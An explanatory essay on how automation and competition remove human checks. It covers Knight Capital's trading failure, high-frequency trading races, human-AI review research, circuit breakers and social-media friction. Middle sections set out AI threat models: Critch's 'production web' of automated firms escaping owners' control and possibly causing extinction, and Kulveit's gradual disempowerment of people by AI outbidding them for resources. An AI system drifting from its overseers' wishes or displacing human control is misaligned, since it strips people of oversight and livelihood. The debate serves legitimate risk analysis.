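Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unwanted purchases worth $3.5 billion and unwanted sales worth $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

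### What an earlier stop would have saved

Knight lost an average of $10.2 million a minute, or about $170,000 a second. At that rate, stopping the router after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million.

The true figure was probably lower, because losses tend to grow faster than the number of shares. Buying twice as many unwanted shares pushes the price roughly twice as far, so the firm loses more on each share when it sells them. If the loss per share doubles too, the total loss quadruples. The table shows both possibilities, assuming that the unwanted positions grew steadily.

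| Router stopped after | Unwanted positions | Loss at an even rate | Loss if it grew with the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million | $23 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million | $460 million |

Positions probably grew unevenly, because the attempted repair spread the fault to more servers. If they grew more slowly than average in the early minutes, stopping quickly would have saved even more.

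Stopping within the first minute would have made Knight's loss manageable rather than disastrous. The firm had survived a loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes. Stopping after ten minutes would have been expensive but would still have prevented most of the loss.

Software could have acted sooner than any person. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. Assuming losses built up at an even rate, Knight would have lost about $140,000 by then.

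### Could Knight have afforded more people?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* presents the Knight failure as an unsurprising result of speed. Branwen argues that a high-frequency trading firm cannot stay profitable with too many people in its loops, so people struggle to diagnose a fault and step in before the losses mount.

The delay from having a person approve each order would have made the router useless to customers who expected a trade within a fraction of a second.

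It explains the Knight failure less well, because most of the missing human checks would not have slowed trading. The SEC found that a second technician could have caught the missed server by double-checking the work, and that monitoring the error emails could also have prevented the failure. A written rule for disconnecting a faulty router would have cost almost nothing. None of these measures requires a person in the loop, and their cost doesn't rise with the number of trades.

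Knight already had people on the loop. They saw the problem early, but they had poor information and no clear instructions, and one of their decisions made the fault worse. More people in the same position might not have helped much. Better preparation probably would have, although staff would still have been under time pressure. If well-prepared staff had taken five minutes to disconnect the router, the estimated loss would have been $51 million or about $6 million, depending on which of the same two methods is used.

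One of Knight's trading groups already shut down some strategies automatically when losses passed a limit, so cost doesn't explain why Knight lacked an automatic stop in this case. After the October 2011 mistake, Knight changed the system that had failed but didn't consider whether its other systems could send out mistaken orders.

Automation still made the mistake much larger than one a broker could have made. Knight's router made more than 4 million mistaken trades in 45 minutes, while a broker completing one trade every ten seconds could have made 270 in that time.

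### Crashes before high-frequency trading

Markets also crashed when people did the trading. On 28 May 1962 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 5.7 per cent with no obvious news to explain it. On 19 October 1987 it fell by 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall.

| Date | Fall in the Dow | How long the fall took | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
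| 28 May 1962 | 5.7% | One trading day | Three days |
| 19 October 1987 | 22.6% | One trading day | About 15 months |
| 6 May 2010 | About 9% at the lowest point | Most of it within minutes | Much of it within 20 minutes |

In 1962 slow human systems made the sell-off worse. The ticker, which printed the price of each trade for investors across the country, ran more than an hour late. Investors couldn't know what price they would get if they sold, but many sold anyway. Delay protects a market when it stops a mistaken action, but late information can cause panic. In 2010 some New York Stock Exchange prices also reached other traders several minutes late, which added to doubts about whether the data were reliable.

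Trading was already partly automated in the 1987 crash. Many funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy based on a computer model, which required them to sell more futures as the market fell. CFTC (1988) examined the role of stock index futures and the systems used to trade them. People still carried out many of the trades in Chicago's trading pits, but they were following a rule that made a falling market fall further. The crash therefore shows that people can carry out a harmful rule without stopping to question it, but not what would have happened in a purely human market.

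The problem of market-makers who can't or won't buy enough in a crash also predates automation. According to Kyle, high-frequency traders used strategies similar to those of human market-makers in earlier decades, only much faster.

The Dow fell much faster in the crash of 6 May 2010 than in that of October 1987. In the worst five minutes of the 2010 crash, it fell by about 600 points, or 1.1 per cent a minute, while the 1987 fall averaged about 0.06 per cent a minute over the day. Comparing the worst few minutes of one crash with the whole day of another exaggerates the difference, but nobody in 1987 had to respond to a market that fell and recovered within minutes.

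The recovery was faster too, probably because programs could return to the market as quickly as they had left it. But there was also little reason for prices to stay low in 2010, since no news that afternoon had made American companies worth 9 per cent less. In 1962, the market recovered in only three days, without modern trading software. After the 1987 crash, many investors seem to have decided that shares had been too expensive beforehand, and faster trading would not have changed their minds.

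It is harder to show that crashes have become more frequent. Cheng Gao and Bruce Mizrach looked for sudden breakdowns in the trading of US shares from 1993 to 2011 and found some in every year. Breakdowns became less common, except during the 2008 financial crisis, after new trading rules in the mid-2000s, when algorithmic trading was growing quickly. The number in 2010 was not unusual.

Their data stop in 2011. By 2016, high-frequency trading made up roughly 55 per cent of US share trading, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016). On 24 August 2015, many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, traded far below the value of those shares, despite safeguards introduced after 2010. A single later event can't establish a trend, and the number of breakdowns is weak evidence of how much damage the worst one could do.

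Investigations have not sped up as trading has. The CFTC finished its final report on the 1987 crash in a little over three months. In 2010 regulators needed almost five months to explain a crash that lasted about half an hour, and prosecutors took nearly five years to charge Sarao.

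## Why competition removes people even when the costs are known

Knight Capital paid heavily for its own mistake, which gave other trading firms good reason to avoid repeating it. Many side effects cost the firm that causes them much less, so it has less reason to prevent them. A platform that stops checking advertisements saves its reviewers' wages, while most of the losses fall on people who believe the scams. Its managers may know this and still stop checking, especially if a competitor already has.

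### Two platforms and their reviewers

Suppose two platforms split $100 million a year of advertising revenue equally, and each spends $10 million on people who review advertisements before they run. Advertisers dislike waiting, so a platform that drops review takes $15 million of revenue from one that keeps it. Each platform that drops review also lets through scams that cost the public $40 million a year. Some users then stop trusting online advertisements in general, which costs each platform $8 million, whichever one ran the scams.

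| | A's profit | B's profit | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | $40m | $40m | $0 |
| Only A drops it | $57m | $17m | $40m |
| Only B drops it | $17m | $57m | $40m |
| Both drop it | $34m | $34m | $80m |

Firm A earns $17 million more if it drops review, whatever firm B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it, and each ends up $6 million worse off than if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing the outcome in advance doesn't help either firm, because a firm that keeps review while the other drops it earns less than it would in any other case.

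A single company that owned both platforms would keep the reviewers, since dropping them would save $20 million but lose $32 million through distrust. So in this example, competition removes them. If the scams did not damage trust, the single owner would drop the reviewers too, and two competitors would each earn $50 million without them and would not want them back. Firms may support a rule that reverses an industry-wide change for everyone if they regret the change, but they will probably oppose one if they profit from it.

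### What would make a platform keep its reviewers

A platform gains by dropping review if

s + b > d + L

Here s is the wages the platform saves, b is the revenue it takes from its rival or avoids losing to it, d is its own loss from distrust, and L is what it expects to pay in fines and compensation. With the numbers above, L has to exceed $17 million to change the decision. Making the platform pay for all $40 million of harm would be enough. If victims recovered only 40 per cent, it would pay $16 million and still drop review. A $100 million fine that regulators imposed one time in ten would also be too weak, because the expected fine would be only $10 million.

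Liability works badly when nobody can trace the harm or when each victim loses very little, as with the musicians who lost royalties to Michael Smith's fake streams.

Reputation helps if people blame the right firm. But even if each platform bore the whole $16 million loss of trust it caused, it would still gain $9 million by dropping review. Customers who can see the difference have more influence, because they can make b negative. If a platform without reviewers lost more than $2 million of business to its rival, instead of gaining $15 million, it would do better to keep them. Customers are more likely to leave over obvious scams than over slightly inaccurate share prices, which few investors would notice.

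Regulation that requires both platforms to review advertisements would restore the $40 million profits, provided a third platform couldn't escape the rule by operating from another country. The two might also keep their reviewers voluntarily if they expect to compete for years. The platform that drops review first gains $17 million once, but then loses $6 million in every year that neither has reviewers, so the gain is gone within three years. A firm close to bankruptcy might ignore those later losses, and voluntary restraint is harder to maintain among many competitors.

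### The race for trading speed

The best measurements of a race like this come from financial markets, where firms compete on speed. Software had already replaced most traders when the measurements were made, so they show what competition does after people have been removed.

When S&P 500 futures jump, arbitrageurs buy from sellers who haven't yet updated their old prices, a practice called latency arbitrage, or "sniping". In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) found that the median duration of these opportunities between the futures and a fund that tracks the same index fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The opportunities remained as profitable as before, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, so firms had to be faster to compete for the same profit.

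Suppose a market-maker is offering shares in the fund at $100.00 when news makes them worth $100.05. The market-maker tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms try to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if all ten are equally fast, each has a one in ten chance of being first. Nine times out of ten, the market-maker loses 5 cents a share. If all ten buy faster equipment, their chances stay the same, but each has to pay for the equipment. A firm that doesn't upgrade when the others do wins no races, and if it is the market-maker, it loses the 5 cents every time. Market-makers cover these losses by quoting wider spreads, which investors pay.

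Ordinary market data omit failed attempts, so they show who won a race but not who else took part. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021; journal version 2022) used records of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange on 43 days in 2015, including attempts to buy or cancel that arrived too late. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in those shares.

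The winner typically beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something on a screen, which is at least 20,000 times as long. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the runner-up's and won only because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost investors about 0.5 basis points, or $50 on a trade of $1 million, and that eliminating them would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent. They estimate that races are worth a total of about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange, and other ways of defining a race give figures from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It also excludes what firms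 spend on trying to win races.

The gains and losses go to different people. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, while other market participants supplied 58 per cent of the quotes that the winners took. A household that buys £10,000 of shares loses about 50p, which is too little to complain about.

Speed made trading cheaper at first, as autoquote did on the New York Stock Exchange. But Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s. Correcting a price in 7 milliseconds instead of 97 makes little difference to a pension fund that will hold the shares for years, but it matters a great deal to a trading firm, because the fastest firm takes the whole profit, however small its lead. So firms kept spending on microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges, and in 2021 on dedicated satellite links.

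This waste depends on a rule that exchanges could change. If they collected orders for a tenth of a second and then matched them all at once, as Budish and colleagues propose, being a few microseconds faster would rarely matter.

### Do autonomous systems always win?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues more broadly that people who use systems that act on their own will beat people who use systems that only advise. Their systems will act better because no one has to approve each step, and will also become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. Customers add to this pressure, since someone who asks for driving directions would usually rather be driven there.

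Military competition may push people out of automated systems, as commercial competition does. Branwen reports signs that operational pressure is leading US drone operators to rubber-stamp decisions. The Pentagon had promised to keep a person involved in the decision, but by 2019 its papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people could only audit afterwards.

Branwen accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the shift to autonomous systems, but expects people to prefer these systems "unless they're considerably worse". That exception could apply to many systems without their users noticing. A trading firm can compare profits with and without a person, but a hospital may not learn for years that its automated system is considerably worse at something the hospital doesn't measure. If competing hospitals can't see the difference either,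 they may adopt the same system to lower their costs.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that specialisation matters more than competition here. In Barak's view, most of a system's intelligence comes from training a very large model to make predictions from a fixed set of data, without taking any actions, and the ability to act is a small addition. Barak's example was GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, for which 99.9 per cent of the computing went into learning to predict text. Developers have since used far more computing to train models through trial and error, so the proportions have changed.

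Barak disputes Branwen's claim about intelligence but leaves his commercial claim mostly intact. He does not argue that people must always stay in the loop, or that autonomous systems won't be useful. A firm could attach a small acting component to a large predictive model and dismiss the person who used to approve the model's suggestions. It would save that person's wages and the time spent waiting for approval, whichever part of the system supplied the intelligence.

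### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition of this kind might end in human extinction. In its story, software first automates management. Companies that adopt it negotiate and produce faster, and the rest go out of business. The automated companies increasingly trade materials, construction and electricity with one another, until this "production web" needs nothing from outside. Board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people. Eventually the web uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. No single company causes this, and the result is the same whichever job or company is automated first.

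Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, objected that the story doesn't explain why the shareholders end up with nothing. A company whose software acted in their interests could automate as fully, join the same network and produce as efficiently. It would then pass the proceeds to its owners, who would presumably want necessities such as water.

Critch answered that serving the owners takes time. At first, an automated chief executive consults the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to consult it less, even after the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all the others to slow down too, but they fail to agree, and competition law makes agreement harder. The boards face the same dilemma as the two platforms in the table, with board meetings in place of reviewers.

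Christiano considers a system faulty if it drifts from its owners' wishes unless they keep checking it, and his remedy is to build a better one. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree. A system can be close enough to what its owners want that they keep using it, while small departures add up over a very large number of decisions if nobody corrects them. Critch expects competition to discourage such corrections.

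Beneath this lies a disagreement about how much of an advantage a company gains by neglecting people. Christiano thinks it is tiny and gives an example. Suppose investors on average save 99 per cent of their income, while one investor saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, Christiano estimates, this investor's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the fraction of the original share that remains is

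10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

so the fall is closer to a third. An investor who saved only half their income would keep about 1 per cent of their original share, but would still be about 100 times richer than at the start. Their difficulty would come with things that growth can't multiply, such as land, because others could far outbid them.

Critch agrees that supporting people costs little in the long run, but worries that in the early stages a country that gives up slightly more human control will get slightly ahead and its rival will copy it, with no single step large enough to alarm a regulator. Christiano asked why the growth-seeking companies would get ahead at all, when owners who care about people can also invest. Critch suggested that organisations with simple goals cooperate more easily, so the production industries of two rival countries might work together better than the countries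 do. Christiano replied that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose business, so competition would select against such cooperation. Critch pointed to the speed and creativity of automated negotiators, but Christiano still has the better argument, because a company that served its owners well could use the same negotiators.

Another participant doubted that governments would allow competition to cause human extinction. The United States, its main allies and China produce about two-fifths of the world's output and a larger share of its computing and AI, and they have regulated companies over much smaller dangers. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance this century that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

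The two sides moved closer together. Critch agreed that the story would stop being plausible if researchers greatly reduced either the failure of systems to do what their owners want or the failure of competitors to reach agreements. The two sides still disagreed about which kind of research was more valuable.

But Christiano's objection is about owners, and many side effects fall on other people. Both platforms in the table could serve their shareholders faithfully while the public lost $80 million a year.

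### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues also think that making each AI system obey its designers isn't enough. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that competition will remove that need. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does most of the work, people will have much less to spend unless they get money some other way. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to look after its citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages.

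Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind. Other pressures also favour replacing people. A company can copy a trained AI system almost at once, whereas an employee needs years of training. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but have few equivalent obligations for software. People who expect machines to take over a profession may also stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and makes the takeover more likely. Automated companies could use their profits to influence the politicians who might otherwise protect human jobs.

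The paper describes two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or state benefits but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is growing. Christiano's investor would face a similar difficulty over land.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. Governments pay pensions to millions of people whose work they no longer need, largely because pensioners vote. If citizens kept their votes and owned a share of the AI companies, directly or through a public fund, they could have an income and some control. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these protections have so far existed only in societies that depended on human work, so nobody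 knows how well they would last without it.

Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of this argument, because their governments can raise a lot of money without much human labour. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument. Norway is an exception, and it invests its oil revenue in a fund for the whole population. But it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government still needs people to run hospitals, teach in schools and serve in the army.

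## What can replace the lost check

The obvious way to replace a lost human check is to put a person back, and many rules on automated decisions require one. This works only if the person can do the job, and decades of research on people who supervise machines give reasons to doubt that they can. Other remedies, such as automatic limits on trading and prompts before users share a post, don't need anyone's constant attention.

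### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) describes industrial plants where software has taken over routine control. The operators still have to watch for faults and step in when one occurs, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Watching an automated system is hard because little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a rarely changing display for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And when a firm has installed software because it decides better and faster than people, the person checking it can't follow its decisions in real time and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

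Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for that. That operator also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

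Doctors may lose skills in a similar way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested this directly. The study covered four Polish centres that had introduced software to help find growths during colonoscopies. It tracked how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without the software. They found them in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. At least one other research group found no loss of skill.

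People also tend to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The public switched to a wrong AI recommendation 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. However, the cadets were just as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice.

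Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

### Checking a program's decisions

Having a person approve every decision keeps them involved, but may still make the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

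In one of these experiments, a program for spotting fake hotel reviews was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people who saw the program's answers 69 per cent. When the task was identifying birds, the program again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the program. Across all the experiments, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the program, and did worse than the program alone by 0.54 where the program was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the program.

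The same researchers found a similar result for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers.

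A simple formula shows why review can stop helping as programs improve. Let a be the share of the program's decisions that are right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. The accuracy after review is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a human reviewer fixes 60 per cent of a program's errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of its correct decisions. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time, review raises accuracy to 94.2 per cent. If the program is right 99 per cent of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to 97.6 per cent, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to change wrongly. Review lowers accuracy once the program is right more than about 97 per cent of the time.

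Advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers, seems to have passed the point where human oversight improves results. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, partly because they were good at judging which program to trust in which position. Once the programs rarely made mistakes that a person could spot, human slips lost more games than this skill won. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares such overseers to drivers who follow satellite navigation, no longer know the way, and make more errors than they correct.

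But the formula gives all errors equal weight. Suppose the 99 per cent accurate program checks 10,000 advertisements and its 100 errors are all scams that it lets through. The reviewer blocks 60 of these scams and wrongly blocks 198 honest advertisements. If a scam does ten times as much harm as a wrongful block, the reviewer is still well worth having.

Reviewers may also do better if they find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first review and found only ten in which participants learned the right answer after each case. In those ten, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12 standard deviations. Without feedback, they did 0.17 standard deviations worse. Neither figure is clearly different from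 zero, and no experiment compared the same task with and without feedback. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with better results when people also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't.

That is discouraging for feeds, where a moderator may never learn what a post did to the people who saw it. A reviewer is most likely to help when they have information the program lacks, when the errors they can catch are serious, and when they soon learn the result. Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having a person check all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI that divided a task did better than those that didn't, though other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

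### Rules that require a person

Letting people overrule a program can make them more willing to use it without improving its results. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which 292 students at a Swiss university predicted other people's results in a maths test. The students could get estimates from a statistical model or from people, and knew that both were equally accurate. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66 per cent chose the model, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

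The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate, though the loss was not statistically significant for the model's estimates. More worryingly, the students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors, where a reviewer is supposed to be most useful, and they made smaller adjustments when they did.

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe and shifts blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who approved its output. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and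 in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit the justification and evidence for public review and approval. An advertising platform could similarly test its reviewers by planting fake scams among real advertisements and counting how many they catch. Airports already test their staff this way by inserting images of weapons into luggage X-rays.

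Even a reviewer who spots an error may not act on it. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, cite research for the European Commission in which overseers decided correctly only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals first. A reviewer whose employer earns money from every click is under the same pressure.

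### Limits and halts in markets

Trading firms can block many bad orders before they reach an exchange. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or duplication of earlier orders suggests a mistake. The European Union's equivalent, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 and also requires alerts within five seconds of a problem and a kill switch that can cancel all of a firm's unfilled orders at once.

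RTS 6 also limits how many times a strategy can run before the system shuts it off and a designated member of staff has to restart it. This restores a human check, but only as often as a person can carry it out.

These rules work only if firms set sensible limits. The American rule already applied when Knight Capital's router failed, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. According to the British regulators, who fined the bank £61.6 million, its controls blocked $255 billion of this and passed the rest to a program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled it. Though badly set, the automatic block did more than the 711 warnings in a pop-up shown to the trader, who could dismiss it without scrolling through them.

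A limit tight enough to catch every mistake would also block some genuine orders, especially on hectic days when clients most need to trade. And firms' limits can't stop a crash in which every firm stays within its own limits.

Exchanges therefore also halt trading. In the United States, the whole stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent below. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. Individual shares have price bands. A large company's shares normally can't trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the last five minutes, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. These bands would have prevented Accenture's shares from trading at one cent, as they did in 2010.

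Bands can cause trouble when many are triggered at once. On 24 August 2015, they triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in individual securities, mostly exchange-traded funds. With some shares halted and others trading, arbitrageurs found it harder to value a fund's shares, so they had more reason to avoid funds that looked cheap.

Halts can also cause the selling they are meant to stop. If trading will stop at a fall of 7 per cent, anyone who needs to sell has a reason to sell at 6 per cent. Economists call this the magnet effect. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a system that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market after a fall of 7 per cent. The system closed the market that day. On 7 January, prices fell by 5 per cent within 15 minutes of the opening, and the fall reached 7 per cent about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended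 the system that evening.

The American halts seem to have gone better. The 7 per cent threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without a significant magnet effect. One likely reason is that the next threshold was another 6 percentage points away, compared with 2 in China. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold and more likely to reach it. This is hard to test on real crashes because nobody can see how far prices would have fallen without the halt.

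The five-second pause in the flash crash was probably less likely to cause a rush to sell before it began. Traders couldn't see the stop orders that triggered the pause, so they had no published price to sell ahead of.

### Making speed matter less

Halts deal with rare emergencies, while speed bumps and batch auctions are meant to change how markets work every day. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. In that time it can update the price of some waiting orders before a faster trader trades against them at the old price. The delay protects slower programs from faster ones, but it is too short for people to step in, since a person takes more than 500 times as long to react.

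A speed bump on one exchange can also shift costs to other traders. In 2015 a Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, began imposing a delay of one to three milliseconds on orders that accept other traders' quotes, but exempted some orders that add new quotes. Haoming Chen and colleagues (2017) found that market-makers on Alpha benefited because they could see trades elsewhere and withdraw their quotes before the delayed orders arrived, but trading costs rose across the Canadian market.

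Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, which would match all the orders in each batch at a single price. If a batch covers a tenth of a second, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals gains from its speed only when news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the batch, which is one time in 10,000. Otherwise every firm has time to respond, so those that want to buy at an old price must outbid one another, and most of the profit goes to the seller.

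The main drawback for investors would be a wait of up to a tenth of a second, which few would notice. Market-makers would be affected more, because they often offset a trade on one exchange with a trade on another, and the other exchange might not have the same delay. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections and data, so they gain from the race for speed. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches, most recently every five seconds, until it switched in March 2020 to the continuous trading that other large exchanges use.

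### Slowing down sharing

Feeds and messaging services can add delay too. In January 2019 WhatsApp limited users worldwide to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, down from 20 in most countries. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times, and later said the number of such messages had fallen by 70 per cent.

The effect of a forwarding limit depends on how keen people are to pass a message on. Suppose one recipient in ten forwards a rumour to as many people as the limit allows. With a limit of 20, each round of forwarding reaches twice as many people as the last. With a limit of five, each round reaches half as many and the rumour dies out. But if four in ten forward it, the number of people reached still doubles every round under the lower limit, instead of growing eightfold. When Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues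 (2019) simulated WhatsApp's limits, they similarly found that the limits delayed messages considerably but did not stop the most viral ones. Forwarding limits also slow true messages as much as false ones.

Prompts ask users to think again. In 2020 Twitter began asking people who were about to share an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first, and reported that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40 per cent more often. Before that year's US presidential election, it also encouraged users to add their own comment when reposting. Total sharing fell by about 20 per cent, but 45 per cent of the extra comments were a single word. Twitter dropped the change in December.

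Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments with about 27,000 participants and found that prompting people to think about accuracy reduced their intention to share false headlines by about 10 per cent. Most of these experiments measured what people said they would share. Matthew Katsaros and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on Twitter, in which users asked to reconsider an offensive post later posted 6 per cent fewer offensive messages than users who weren't asked. A prompt is much weaker than an editor's refusal, because the person who wants to share still decides. People who see the same prompt every day may also learn to dismiss it, as the Citigroup trader dismissed the warnings.

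Labels on AI-made content rely on the reader too. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe or share it, even if it was true or a person had written it. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect. AI labels help people who want to avoid AI-made videos or songs, but they are a poor guide to accuracy. They could also harm publishers who use AI to write true stories.

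### Changing what a feed ranks by

A platform can also improve the objective, for instance by asking users which posts they want to see and training its software to predict their answers. Milli and colleagues tried this in their audit of Twitter. Selecting the posts users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content compared with Twitter's own ranking. It may also have reduced users' exposure to the other political side. The researchers could test this only on posts users had already rated, so they couldn't tell whether people would use such a feed for as long as Twitter's own.

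In 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and had shown those posts to fewer people. Users saw less of this material, but they also opened Facebook less often. Facebook then adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits, giving up part of the better objective to protect the old one.

A better measure doesn't always reduce engagement in the long run. When Facebook sent some users fewer notifications, they visited less at first, but after about a year they were using the app more than before. A loop that evaluates changes after three days would have rejected this one.

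Another approach, which researchers call bridging, rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Suppose 90 per cent of left-wing users and 10 per cent of right-wing users like one post, while 50 and 45 per cent like another. If the two groups are the same size, the first post gets slightly more likes overall. But if posts are ranked by the percentage of likes from whichever group liked them less, the second post is far ahead, at 45 per cent to 10.

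X uses a version of this for Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. The software models each rating as

rating = m + u + n + v × k

Here m is the average rating, u is how generous the rater is, v is the rater's viewpoint and k is how strongly the note appeals to that viewpoint. The remainder, n, is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint. X shows the note only if n is high enough. A note that only one side likes gets a large k and a small n.

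Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that after a note appeared on a post, it got 46 per cent fewer reposts and 44 per cent fewer likes than similar posts without notes. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller, because most of its spread had happened before the note appeared. The time volunteers need to reach agreement is a weakness, since the post keeps circulating while they rate the note.

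There is less evidence on ranking a whole feed this way. It might favour bland posts, or hide a true claim that one side rejects.

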